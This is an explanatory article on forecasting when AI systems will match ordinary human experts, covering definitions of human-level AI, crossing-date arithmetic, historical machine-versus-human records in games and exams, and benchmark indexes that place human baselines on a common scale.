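# Forecasting when AI will match ordinary human experts

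## What it means for AI to match an ordinary expert

Forecasts of expert-level AI estimate when AI systems will do some kind of skilled work as well as the people who do it for a living. Most now concern large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, and the agents that developers build by giving these models tools like a web browser or a code editor. AI companies, research institutes, academic survey teams and professional forecasters all publish dates. Forecasters who agree about AI can still give dates years apart because they have different work or different people in mind.

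A forecaster needs a narrower question than "When will AI reach human level?", such as "In what year will the best AI systems score as high as a particular group of accountants on a particular test of tax accounting?"

An *everyday expert* is a person of ordinary competence in a skilled occupation, such as the accountant a small firm would hire, not a trainee or the specialist other accountants consult. A *task family* is a group of related tasks that the forecaster judges together, such as software engineering or legal drafting. The *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same test the AI takes. An AI system reaches *parity* when its score equals that baseline, and the *crossing date* is when a projected AI trend reaches the baseline.

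Whether AI has reached parity depends on which experts it is compared with and on which task. The same system can match one group of accountants and trail another. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI as "crossing" expert baselines, and notes that the human baseline does not itself improve. Treating the recorded human scores as fixed keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is an idealisation, because accountants get better software too, and a baseline from people who worked without it slowly goes out of date.

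### How wide "human level" is

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the phrase is Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI". It ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they can match. AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, though definitions differ. The scale has five steps above a zero level for ordinary software.

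| Level | Name | Standard | Single-purpose system that Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
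| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

People use "human level" for anything from the second row to the fourth. The labels are also confusing, because an ordinary expert, someone near the middle of an occupation, belongs at "Competent", while "Expert" means the top tenth. A forecast of "expert-level AI" might refer to either level.

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rule matters a great deal for rarer skills. If only one adult in a hundred can draft a commercial contract, a system could beat 99% of all adults and still be worse than everyone who drafts contracts for a living.

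*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from the same company, uses a broader population. It proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and placing each AI system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. This is a sensible choice for measuring ten broad faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, rather than occupations. But on most professional work, the median adult in that sample is a far lower bar than the median practitioner.

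General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts people by credentials into average humans (typically online crowd workers), skilled generalists with advanced education in another field, domain experts and top performers, with separate entries for committees. It defines a "domain expert" as a PhD-level specialist or an expert professional, which is broad enough to include both a doctoral student and a researcher with twenty years of experience. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "human-competitive" for AI that performs a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional, which is closer to the idea of an ordinary expert. It uses "expert-competitive" for a higher level of performance.

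Forecasts can also differ in how they treat cost. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can reproduce a person's work at any price from AI that can do so at a person's price. A system that needs ten billion dollars a year to do one employee's job would show that human-level AI is technically possible, but it would be nowhere near human level for an employer's purposes. Differences in quality raise a similar problem. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Whether these machines match hairdressers depends on whether the forecast is about skill or jobs.

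### Four choices behind every date

Every crossing date rests on a choice of tasks, people, measure and trend. Forecasters do not always state all four.

A forecast of when AI will match experts applies only to the kind of tasks it is based on, and those tasks may cover only part of the work their label suggests. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents perform, draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Much real work in those occupations involves other people and unwritten goals, so the date when AI matches experts on METR's tasks may not apply to that work.

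A forecaster must also decide how to combine tasks within a family. AI ability is jagged, meaning that a system can be better than experts at some tasks and worse than novices at others. Suppose a system drafts contract clauses better than most lawyers but regularly misses conflicts between clauses. Its average score might equal the lawyers' average, even though no client could use its contracts unchecked. Morris and colleagues rate a system at a given level only if it reaches that level on most tasks, but they don't specify what proportion counts as "most". Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a profile, with a separate human comparison for each faculty. To get a single date from that profile, a forecaster must decide which weaknesses matter.

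The comparison also depends on which people are tested. METR's comparison group seem similar to ordinary experts, as they are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes such a newcomer two hours, and someone who already knows the project would usually finish sooner. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. For anyone described as an expert, it also asks for their field and their education or experience, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell what "expert" means. Many baselines fall short of this standard, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,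 a paper on human baselines, call for more rigour and transparency.

Comparing AI with human experts also means choosing the conditions each works under. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions and access to tools. Morris and colleagues see a case for letting the conditions vary with the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

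The measure is the number the forecaster plots over time. One option is an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many standard tests (benchmarks). Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. Another option is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Its units are easy to understand, but it has no human score to overtake, so the forecaster has to choose and justify a task length that represents the job, perhaps a working day or a working month.

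The last element is the trend, the assumption about how the measure will grow. A straight line adds the same amount each year, while an exponential multiplies by the same factor. METR also considered a logistic curve, which rises like an exponential and later levels off, but rejected it because the data showed no sign of levelling off. METR points out that without such a sign, small differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it doesn't show whether a ceiling exists.

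### The arithmetic of a crossing date

For a measure that grows along a straight line, the wait is the remaining gap divided by the speed:

**years to wait = (human score − AI score) ÷ yearly growth**

Suppose the best AI system scores 140 on an index, the human baseline is 155, and the best score rises by 15 points a year. The gap is 15 points, so the crossing date is one year away.

If 155 is the median professional's score and the forecaster instead uses the 90th percentile, which is 170 in this invented case, the gap becomes 30 points and the wait becomes two years, even though the AI hasn't changed. If growth also doubles, to 30 points a year, the wait falls back to one year, or to six months with the original baseline of 155. Agreement between two forecasters who both predict one year would therefore mean very little if one assumed a low baseline and slow progress and the other a high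 baseline and fast progress.

A forecast crossing date moves more when growth is slower than expected than when it is faster by the same amount. At 15 points a year, an AI would close a 15-point gap in 12 months. At 20 points a year it would take nine months, and at 10 points a year it would take 18. The range around a crossing date should therefore usually extend further on the late side. The AI's current score is also uncertain. METR cautions that its published measurements are not a complete record of the most capable models, and a forecaster who starts from an outdated score will get a date that is too late.

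For a measure that grows exponentially, the useful quantity is the doubling time, the time in which the measure doubles:

**time to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)**

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI can complete two-hour tasks at the chosen success rate and the target is 16 hours. Going from 2 to 16 takes three doublings (4, 8, 16), so if the doubling time is six months, the wait is 18 months. Raising the target to 32 hours adds one more doubling and extends the wait to two years. Halving the doubling time to three months cuts the original wait to nine months.

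The arrival date this formula gives is much less sensitive to errors in the target than to errors in the speed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at a doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of a year, the same error would move the date by 40 months. These figures apply only to errors that shift every measurement by the same factor. If the tests overstate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, the doubling time itself is wrong, and every date that depends on it moves in proportion.

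The choice of trend can matter more than all of this. In the invented example, a six-month doubling time means that the AI managed half-hour tasks a year ago and manages two-hour tasks now. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those two measurements would see growth of 1.5 hours a year and, with 14 hours still to go, would put the crossing date more than nine years away. An exponential through the same two points puts it 18 months away. It takes more than two measurements to tell which trend better fits past progress. METR found that an exponential fitted its measurements from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did.

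The two formulas are closely related, because the logarithm of an exponential measure follows a straight line, and the first formula then applies to it. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues on these grounds that the steady rise in Epoch AI's index and the steep rise in METR's time horizons are essentially the same trend on different vertical scales, and that neither scale shows how much better one system really is than another. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is stricter about ordinary test scores. It advises against extending their trend lines at all unless the scores have natural units, because a designer who fills a test with problems of similar difficulty can produce a sudden jump in scores that has little to do with AI.

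Whether an AI system has already passed a human baseline depends on which score is higher, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that. Predicting when a system will pass the baseline also requires estimating the remaining gap and the rate of progress, and both depend on the scale. So a claim that AI has reached parity on a test can be better supported than a claim that it will do so in two years, even when both come from the same chart.

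Forecasters can estimate these numbers from several kinds of evidence. Earlier tasks show how long machines took to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Test scores and the length of tasks AI can complete show its current level and how fast it is improving. Blind comparisons with professionals and data from real work help show whether test results carry over to the job. Expert panels and models of AI progress help forecasters judge whether the improvement will last.

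## How long machines took to pass the human range in earlier tasks

Machines overtook people at chess, Go and several other tasks before large language models existed. AI Impacts (2020) gathered the records in a series of short case studies. For each task, it chose a low and a high human score, found when a machine first reached each one, and calculated the time between the two dates.

Chess has the best records because players use Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the human range from 800, a beginner's rating, to the highest rating any person has held. The Bernstein program played at about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, so machines took about 49 years to cross the range. IBM's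 Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The 1957 date is less certain than the 2006 one because it comes from a book that gives no source. Another chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing time longer.

| Task | Lower level and year reached | Upper level and year reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
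| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye disease) | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | About 20 years |
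| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Some of these figures are rough. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had little data on early programs, which did not play in tournaments. The 30-year figure for Go is therefore a minimum. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia articles that contradict one another. The draughts program Chinook took the 1994 title after six draws, when illness forced the champion, Marion Tinsley, to withdraw.

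The end point in the StarCraft study is below the level of the best players. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, labels it "superhuman", but the evidence is that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one strong professional. Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, a complaint Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers mostly correct. For eye disease, Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives "around ten years", although the two systems it compares are 20 years apart, from 1996 and 2016. The 1996 system was already close to specialist level, so those 20 years cover only the last part of the human range.

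Machines crossed the human range quickly only on ImageNet, where the human baselines come from very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) based the untrained level on five people, whose median score was 81%, and the trained level on a single annotator with a 5.1% error rate. The 2012 system that passed the untrained level got about 85% right, still below the best of the five, at 89%. A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, used different milestones and also found a quick crossing, with machines going from beginner to superhuman in four years, from 2013 to 2017. The crossing was slow in every game. In limit hold'em, a form of poker, the same project found that programs took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable.

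### The dispute over the width of the human range

Machines' slow progress through the human range in games surprised people who thought that all human minds are close together in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people see a vast distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they only compare humans with other humans. The two have the same brain structures, and on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, they would be almost side by side. The essay is about the design of brains and gives no dates, but many readers inferred from it that once AI matched the least able people, it would soon pass the most able.

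Chess programs instead spent about half a century between those two levels. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence from people at work, including a 1957 study in which the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated the distance, but noted that AI has spent only a small part of its 75-year history crossing it.

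In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked why machines need decades to get from a mediocre human's level to a champion's if human brains differ so little. He considered four explanations.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had proposed one explanation for the wide range of human ability, which is that everyone carries some harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* concludes that a genius may be much harder to design than an idiot, even if their brains are very similar. Alexander found this plausible but incomplete, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

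Another possible explanation is that human brains did not evolve to play chess. Alexander compares the chess player to a child whose powerful computer can run only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game. The calculator will be terrible however good the computer is. On this account, weak players use very little of their brain's capacity for chess, and strong players have found a way to use more. Driving is hard to explain this way, because it draws on vision and movement, which brains did evolve to handle. Yet self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

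Machines might also pass through the human range slowly because their abilities are uneven, and their strengths and weaknesses average out within that range for years. Alexander accepted that this happens but could not see why the average should fall there so often.

The last explanation is that the human range is enormous. Most of the variation in size among animals is found among whales, and humans might be to intelligence what whales are to size. Alexander thought this fitted the data very well, though he found it shocking. Steady progress would take a long time to cross such a wide range. But if evolution produced that range quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up, and progress might not stay steady.

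*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* explains part of the puzzle by distinguishing the ability to learn from competence. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player in history, has practised for hours a day since the age of five. Someone who has never practised would be hopeless against him, but might learn at a fairly similar rate. The range of human learning ability could therefore be narrow, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, while the range of competence is as wide as the game records imply. Crossing dates depend on competence, not on how quickly people learned the task, so the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect machines to cross the range quickly.

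### Why recent crossings have been faster

The clearest recent case is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that the answers can't be found with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34% with web access and more than half an hour per question. Guessing would score 25%. Published scores for experts in the relevant field range from about 65% to 74%.

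*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) lists the scores of OpenAI's models on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in the GPQA benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 28% in November 2022, barely better than chance, and GPT-4 scored 36% in March 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that a new model, o1, scored 77% and beat the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited to take the test. Models thus went from near chance to expert accuracy in 22 months, and from the accuracy of skilled non-experts to that of experts in about 18. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 91%.

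AI progressed at a similar speed on other tests. In a July 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues estimated that AI systems usually go from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years, if they reach it at all. Their best-supported cases are GPQA and the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad, using days of computing and relying on experts to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

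The chess and GPQA figures differ partly because the chess figure runs to the best player in the world, while the GPQA figure stops at an ordinary expert. AI Impacts cites 1500 as an average chess player's rating and 2200 as professional level. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, and at that pace they would have taken about 16 years to climb from average to professional. That is a fairer comparison for forecasting when AI will match ordinary experts, and it is still about ten times as long as the GPQA crossing took.

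Faster growth in the inputs to AI development could account for much of the rest, since AI would then cross a range of fixed width in fewer years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these give roughly 13.5-fold annual growth in effective computing power.

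*How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) makes a rough estimate by treating all differences in human intelligence as differences in the number of neurons. On that assumption, the greatest genius among ten billion people has about six times the "effective" neurons of the median person, and a language model six times as large needs about 36 times as much computing power to train. A 36-fold increase takes about 17 months if effective computing power grows 13.5-fold a year, but about ten years if it doubles every two years. The figure of 36 deserves little trust, because it assumes that intelligence follows a bell curve. One commenter replied that if the underlying traits multiply instead of adding up, the distribution could have a much longer upper tail. But however wide the human range is, crossing it would take about seven times as long at the slower growth rate.

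More computing power doesn't produce the same progress in every task. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. The number of sequences multiplies with each extra move, so exponentially faster computers could look only a few moves further ahead. Better methods can suddenly speed up slow progress. According to Alexander, no program had beaten a Go professional in an even game by September 2015. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March.

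Progress was also fast because the models are general-purpose. Engineers built chess programs only to play chess, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which raised its scores on many tests at once. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Language models also learn a great deal of science from their training text before they take a new test, and the 18 months don't include the time that took. The best language models went from barely coherent in 2019 to expert accuracy on GPQA in about five years, which is still fast compared with chess or Go.

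Exams may also cover a narrower range of human ability than games do. On GPQA, experts score only 30 to 40 percentage points higher than skilled people from other fields. In chess, the Elo formula implies that a beginner rated 800 would score about one point in 130,000 games against Kasparov at his peak.

Competitive programming is a good test of this explanation because the contest site Codeforces rates people on a wide, Elo-type scale. *CodeElo* (2025) found that the 10th percentile of rated users was 383, the 90th was 1603 and the 99th was 2157. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated a rating of 1238 for DeepMind's AlphaCode. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings of 808 for GPT-4o and 1673 for o1. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 exaggerates the pace, since AlphaCode had passed 808 two years before GPT-4o. From AlphaCode to o1,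 the gain was 435 points in about two and a half years, or roughly 170 a year. That is four times the average pace in chess, although a point may not mean quite the same thing on the two scales. AI also moved quickly across a wide human range, so a narrow range can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of tests also makes recent progress look faster. Designers tend to write new tests that current models fail but might soon pass. Recent tests also haven't existed long enough for slow crossings to be counted. GPQA appeared in November 2023, so any crossing on it that Margondai and colleagues could have counted in July 2026 had to take less than three years from the test's release. If AI will need 20 years to match experts on another test from 2023, that test can't be on a list of crossings yet.

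### What a handful of cases can support

Forecasters use a set of past cases like these, called a reference class, to judge how long the next case is likely to take. This one is small, and AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games. It also excludes failures by design, because the AI Impacts prompt behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* asked about skills "where machines have surpassed humans". Household work would not qualify, since Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Leaving out tasks on which machines have not yet surpassed humans makes the average time to pass the human range look shorter than it is.

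The recent cases are also not fully independent, because the crossing on GPQA and the jumps on the AIME and Codeforces came from the same model in the same month. They are closer to one observation of what reasoning training can do than to three observations of how long AI takes to master a subject. The model's gains over GPT-4o were uneven even within GPQA, with scores rising from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology.

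An average of these times would therefore be a poor guide to when AI will match ordinary lawyers or accountants. The cases are much more useful for ruling out general laws, because one sound counterexample is enough, however it was chosen. Chess is a counterexample to the claim that machines always go quickly from beginner to champion, and GPQA to the claim that reaching expert scores always takes decades. When an AI reaches novice level in a new task family, expert level could be 18 months or several decades away, and forecasters need measurements of progress on that kind of work to narrow that range.

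## Projecting test scores against human scores

A forecaster can extend a test's trend towards a human score only while the test still separates better AI models from worse ones. Most tests stop doing so within a few years, and some within months, because the leading models score too close to full marks. Tracking progress for longer requires combining results from many tests, which is awkward because the tests differ in difficulty and few models have been run on all of them.

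### Putting many tests on one scale

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating every test-taker's ability and every test's difficulty together, from the scores alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method to compare AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach.

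Two models that took different tests can be compared if a third model took both. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test was, so all three models can go on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's ability to its score:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

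Each AI model has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a model is expected to score 50%. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-curve, which is flat near 0% for models far below the test's difficulty, steep in the middle, and flat again near 100%. The slope sets how steep the middle is.

Two tests on the index, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same gain in ability adds more than twice as many percentage points on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, which is a good reason not to compare raw percentages across tests.

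Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no release dates or computing-power figures, yet the estimated ability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Growth may have sped up in spring 2024, since the best fit has 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. A forecast made in September 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, would have been slightly too low.

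The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI chose to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. The highest score Epoch AI lists rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a rate of about 15 points a year. By October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Individual scores are less certain than such rankings suggest. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159 to 165, which is equal to nearly five months of progress at the recent pace.

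Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because nobody has released question-level results for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index.

A single overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 167. The software engineering score is therefore a better choice for comparing AI with programmers.

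A single number may also describe AI ability less well than it used to. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released since September 2024. The later group has only four models, and the leading ones scored near the maximum on some tests, which weakens the correlations between scores. The drop is therefore weak evidence, and a larger sample could reverse it.

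### Adding people to the scale

The index has no human baseline, so it can't be used alone to predict when AI will match human scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added baselines in two 2026 studies. It collected published human scores, sorted them into the groups described earlier, from average humans to top performers, and entered each group into the calculation as if it were another AI model.

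The first study used one scale, in the same kind of units as Ho and colleagues' paper.

| Human group | Estimated ability | Scores behind the estimate | When AI passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Three, on general-knowledge and science questions | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Four, on science, mathematics (two tests) and computer use | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Three, from two tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU) | 2025 |
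| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Two, on research mathematics and finance | Not yet passed at the time of the study |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Two, on competition mathematics and locating photographs | October 2027 (projected) |

The lab got the last date by fitting a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each point in time. The 95% interval for that date runs from May 2027 to March 2028.

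That interval looks too narrow. GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, had an estimated ability of 2.81, which is 1.72 units below the top performers' 4.53. To close that gap between August 2025 and October 2027, AI would have to gain about 0.79 units a year. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, AI would reach the top performers' level in about September 2028, six months after the interval ends. The two rates aren't exactly comparable, because the lab left out some benchmarks and refitted the scale. The human level is also uncertain because it depends on only two scores. An error of half a unit seems quite possible, and would move the date by almost eight months even at the faster pace.

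With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The lab had to remove eight benchmarks to get the human groups into a sensible order.

This happened because the method bases a test's difficulty on how well AI models do on it. Visual puzzles and common-sense questions have been hard for AI and easy for people, so people who do well on them are rated as very able. For example, crowd workers scored 77% on ARC-AGI. Using Epoch AI's difficulty and slope for that test, this converts to an index score of about 151, just above GPT-5.

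Domain experts got no such boost, because their published scores come almost entirely from hard science exams, on which even experts miss many questions. A chemist would presumably do at least as well as a crowd worker on the puzzles, but the calculation included no chemists' puzzle scores and couldn't account for this in any other way. When the lab filled some gaps with its own guesses, most expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high.

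Leaving out the eight benchmarks fixes the order, but it also removes many of the tests on which people have done best against AI. So the claim that "AI passed domain experts in 2025" applies to technical and scientific test questions. The lab acknowledges this and warns that the result does not mean AI can do the experts' jobs.

### Four skills instead of one

At the end of August 2026, the lab published a second version that gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, plus a difficulty, and the S-curve converts the weighted sum into an expected score. For multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score that guessing would produce.

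The lab named the four abilities only after the method had identified them, by looking at which benchmarks depended almost exclusively on each one.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI in August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | None left |
| Agentic work (long tasks with tools) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
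| Fluid reasoning | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average humans, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below the human groups | None given |

The human lead in the last row is an artefact of outdated testing. No leading model has been run on the tests that define that row, and most of those tests were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, which developers have long since replaced.

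The result for science is better supported, but it comes from tests that reward remembering facts from across a whole field, and a chemist's training covers only part of that field. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, specialists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. In the lab's results, every model since 2023 scores above the human groups in science, though nobody thinks the 2023 models were better scientists than human experts.

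The agentic and fluid-reasoning dates need more caution because they rest on so few scores. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, compared with about a fifth in Ho and colleagues' data. The average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and the lab got different sets of abilities when it ran the calculation several times.

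To get a stable answer, the lab added two assumptions. It required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, skilled generalists at least as good as average humans, and committees at least as good as their members. It also nudged its estimates for each new model in a family, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, towards being higher than for the one before. Both assumptions are reasonable, and they improved predictions of scores that the lab had held back. But because the first assumption already placed experts at or above average humans, the second study could estimate only the size of the gap between them.

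Even then, the ten final runs split between two answers that fit the scores equally well. Six gave the dates in the table. The other four put the human groups much lower on agentic work and somewhat higher on fluid reasoning. In those four runs, AI will soon be ahead of every human group on agentic work, including the committees, but has not yet caught up with the average human on fluid reasoning.

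The present data are not enough to choose between the two answers, so the range for each date should cover both. The six-to-four split does not give the main dates a 60% chance of being right, because where a run ends up depends partly on where it starts. Even the six runs that agree have wide 95% intervals, which extend years past the central dates, in some cases almost to 2035.

The method also adds the four abilities together, so a model can make up for poor reasoning with excellent knowledge. This is a weakness for professional work, because many jobs require both. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

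### What the human scores rest on

GPQA Diamond has the best-known expert baseline of these tests, and there are two versions of it. Experts who checked the questions for the test's designers scored 81%, and PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 70%. o1 scored 77%, which is higher than the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than those who checked the questions.

The effect of this disagreement on the forecast date depends on the slope. If GPQA Diamond had ARC-AGI's slope, the two expert scores would be three index points apart, or between two and three months of progress at 15 points a year. With WeirdML's slope, they would be eight points apart, or about six months. So the disagreement moves the date by less than many of the other choices a forecaster makes.

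The way the designers chose the questions probably explains part of the difference. They put questions into the Diamond set because experts tended to get them right and most non-experts got them wrong, which raises the first experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score. The skilled non-experts got only 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The group OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so 70% is the fairer baseline, though it comes from one group on one test.

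Other baselines are weaker. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and its creators estimated the "expert" score of 90% rather than measuring it by testing a group of experts. The lab treated this figure as a domain-expert score in its first study and as a score for top high-school students in its second, after noting that it was worked out from the 95th percentile of student results. The lab also reclassified a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on the MATH benchmark, from "top performer" in the first study to "domain expert" in the second. The skilled-generalist baseline on MATH was the 40% scored by one computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics.

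These changes of label matter because each group has so few scores. In the first study, the top-performer level was based on two scores, one from the medallist and one from the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Those two scores give no reason to think there is a general level of human excellence that AI will reach in October 2027.

The scores for committees of experts are just as hard to interpret. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, several teams of subject experts and exceptional undergraduates had four and a half hours, and the committee's score of 35% is the share of problems that at least one team solved. On the finance and law tests in PRBench, the 80% figure is how often human experts agreed with one another, not a committee's score on the test.

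The second study has no committee scores from SWE-Bench Pro or the Remote Labor Index, the tests that best represent agentic work, and no domain-expert scores from ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2. The projected dates for committees on agentic work and for experts on fluid reasoning therefore depend on scores from other tests and on the assumption about how the groups rank. These dates are the least reliable in the two studies.

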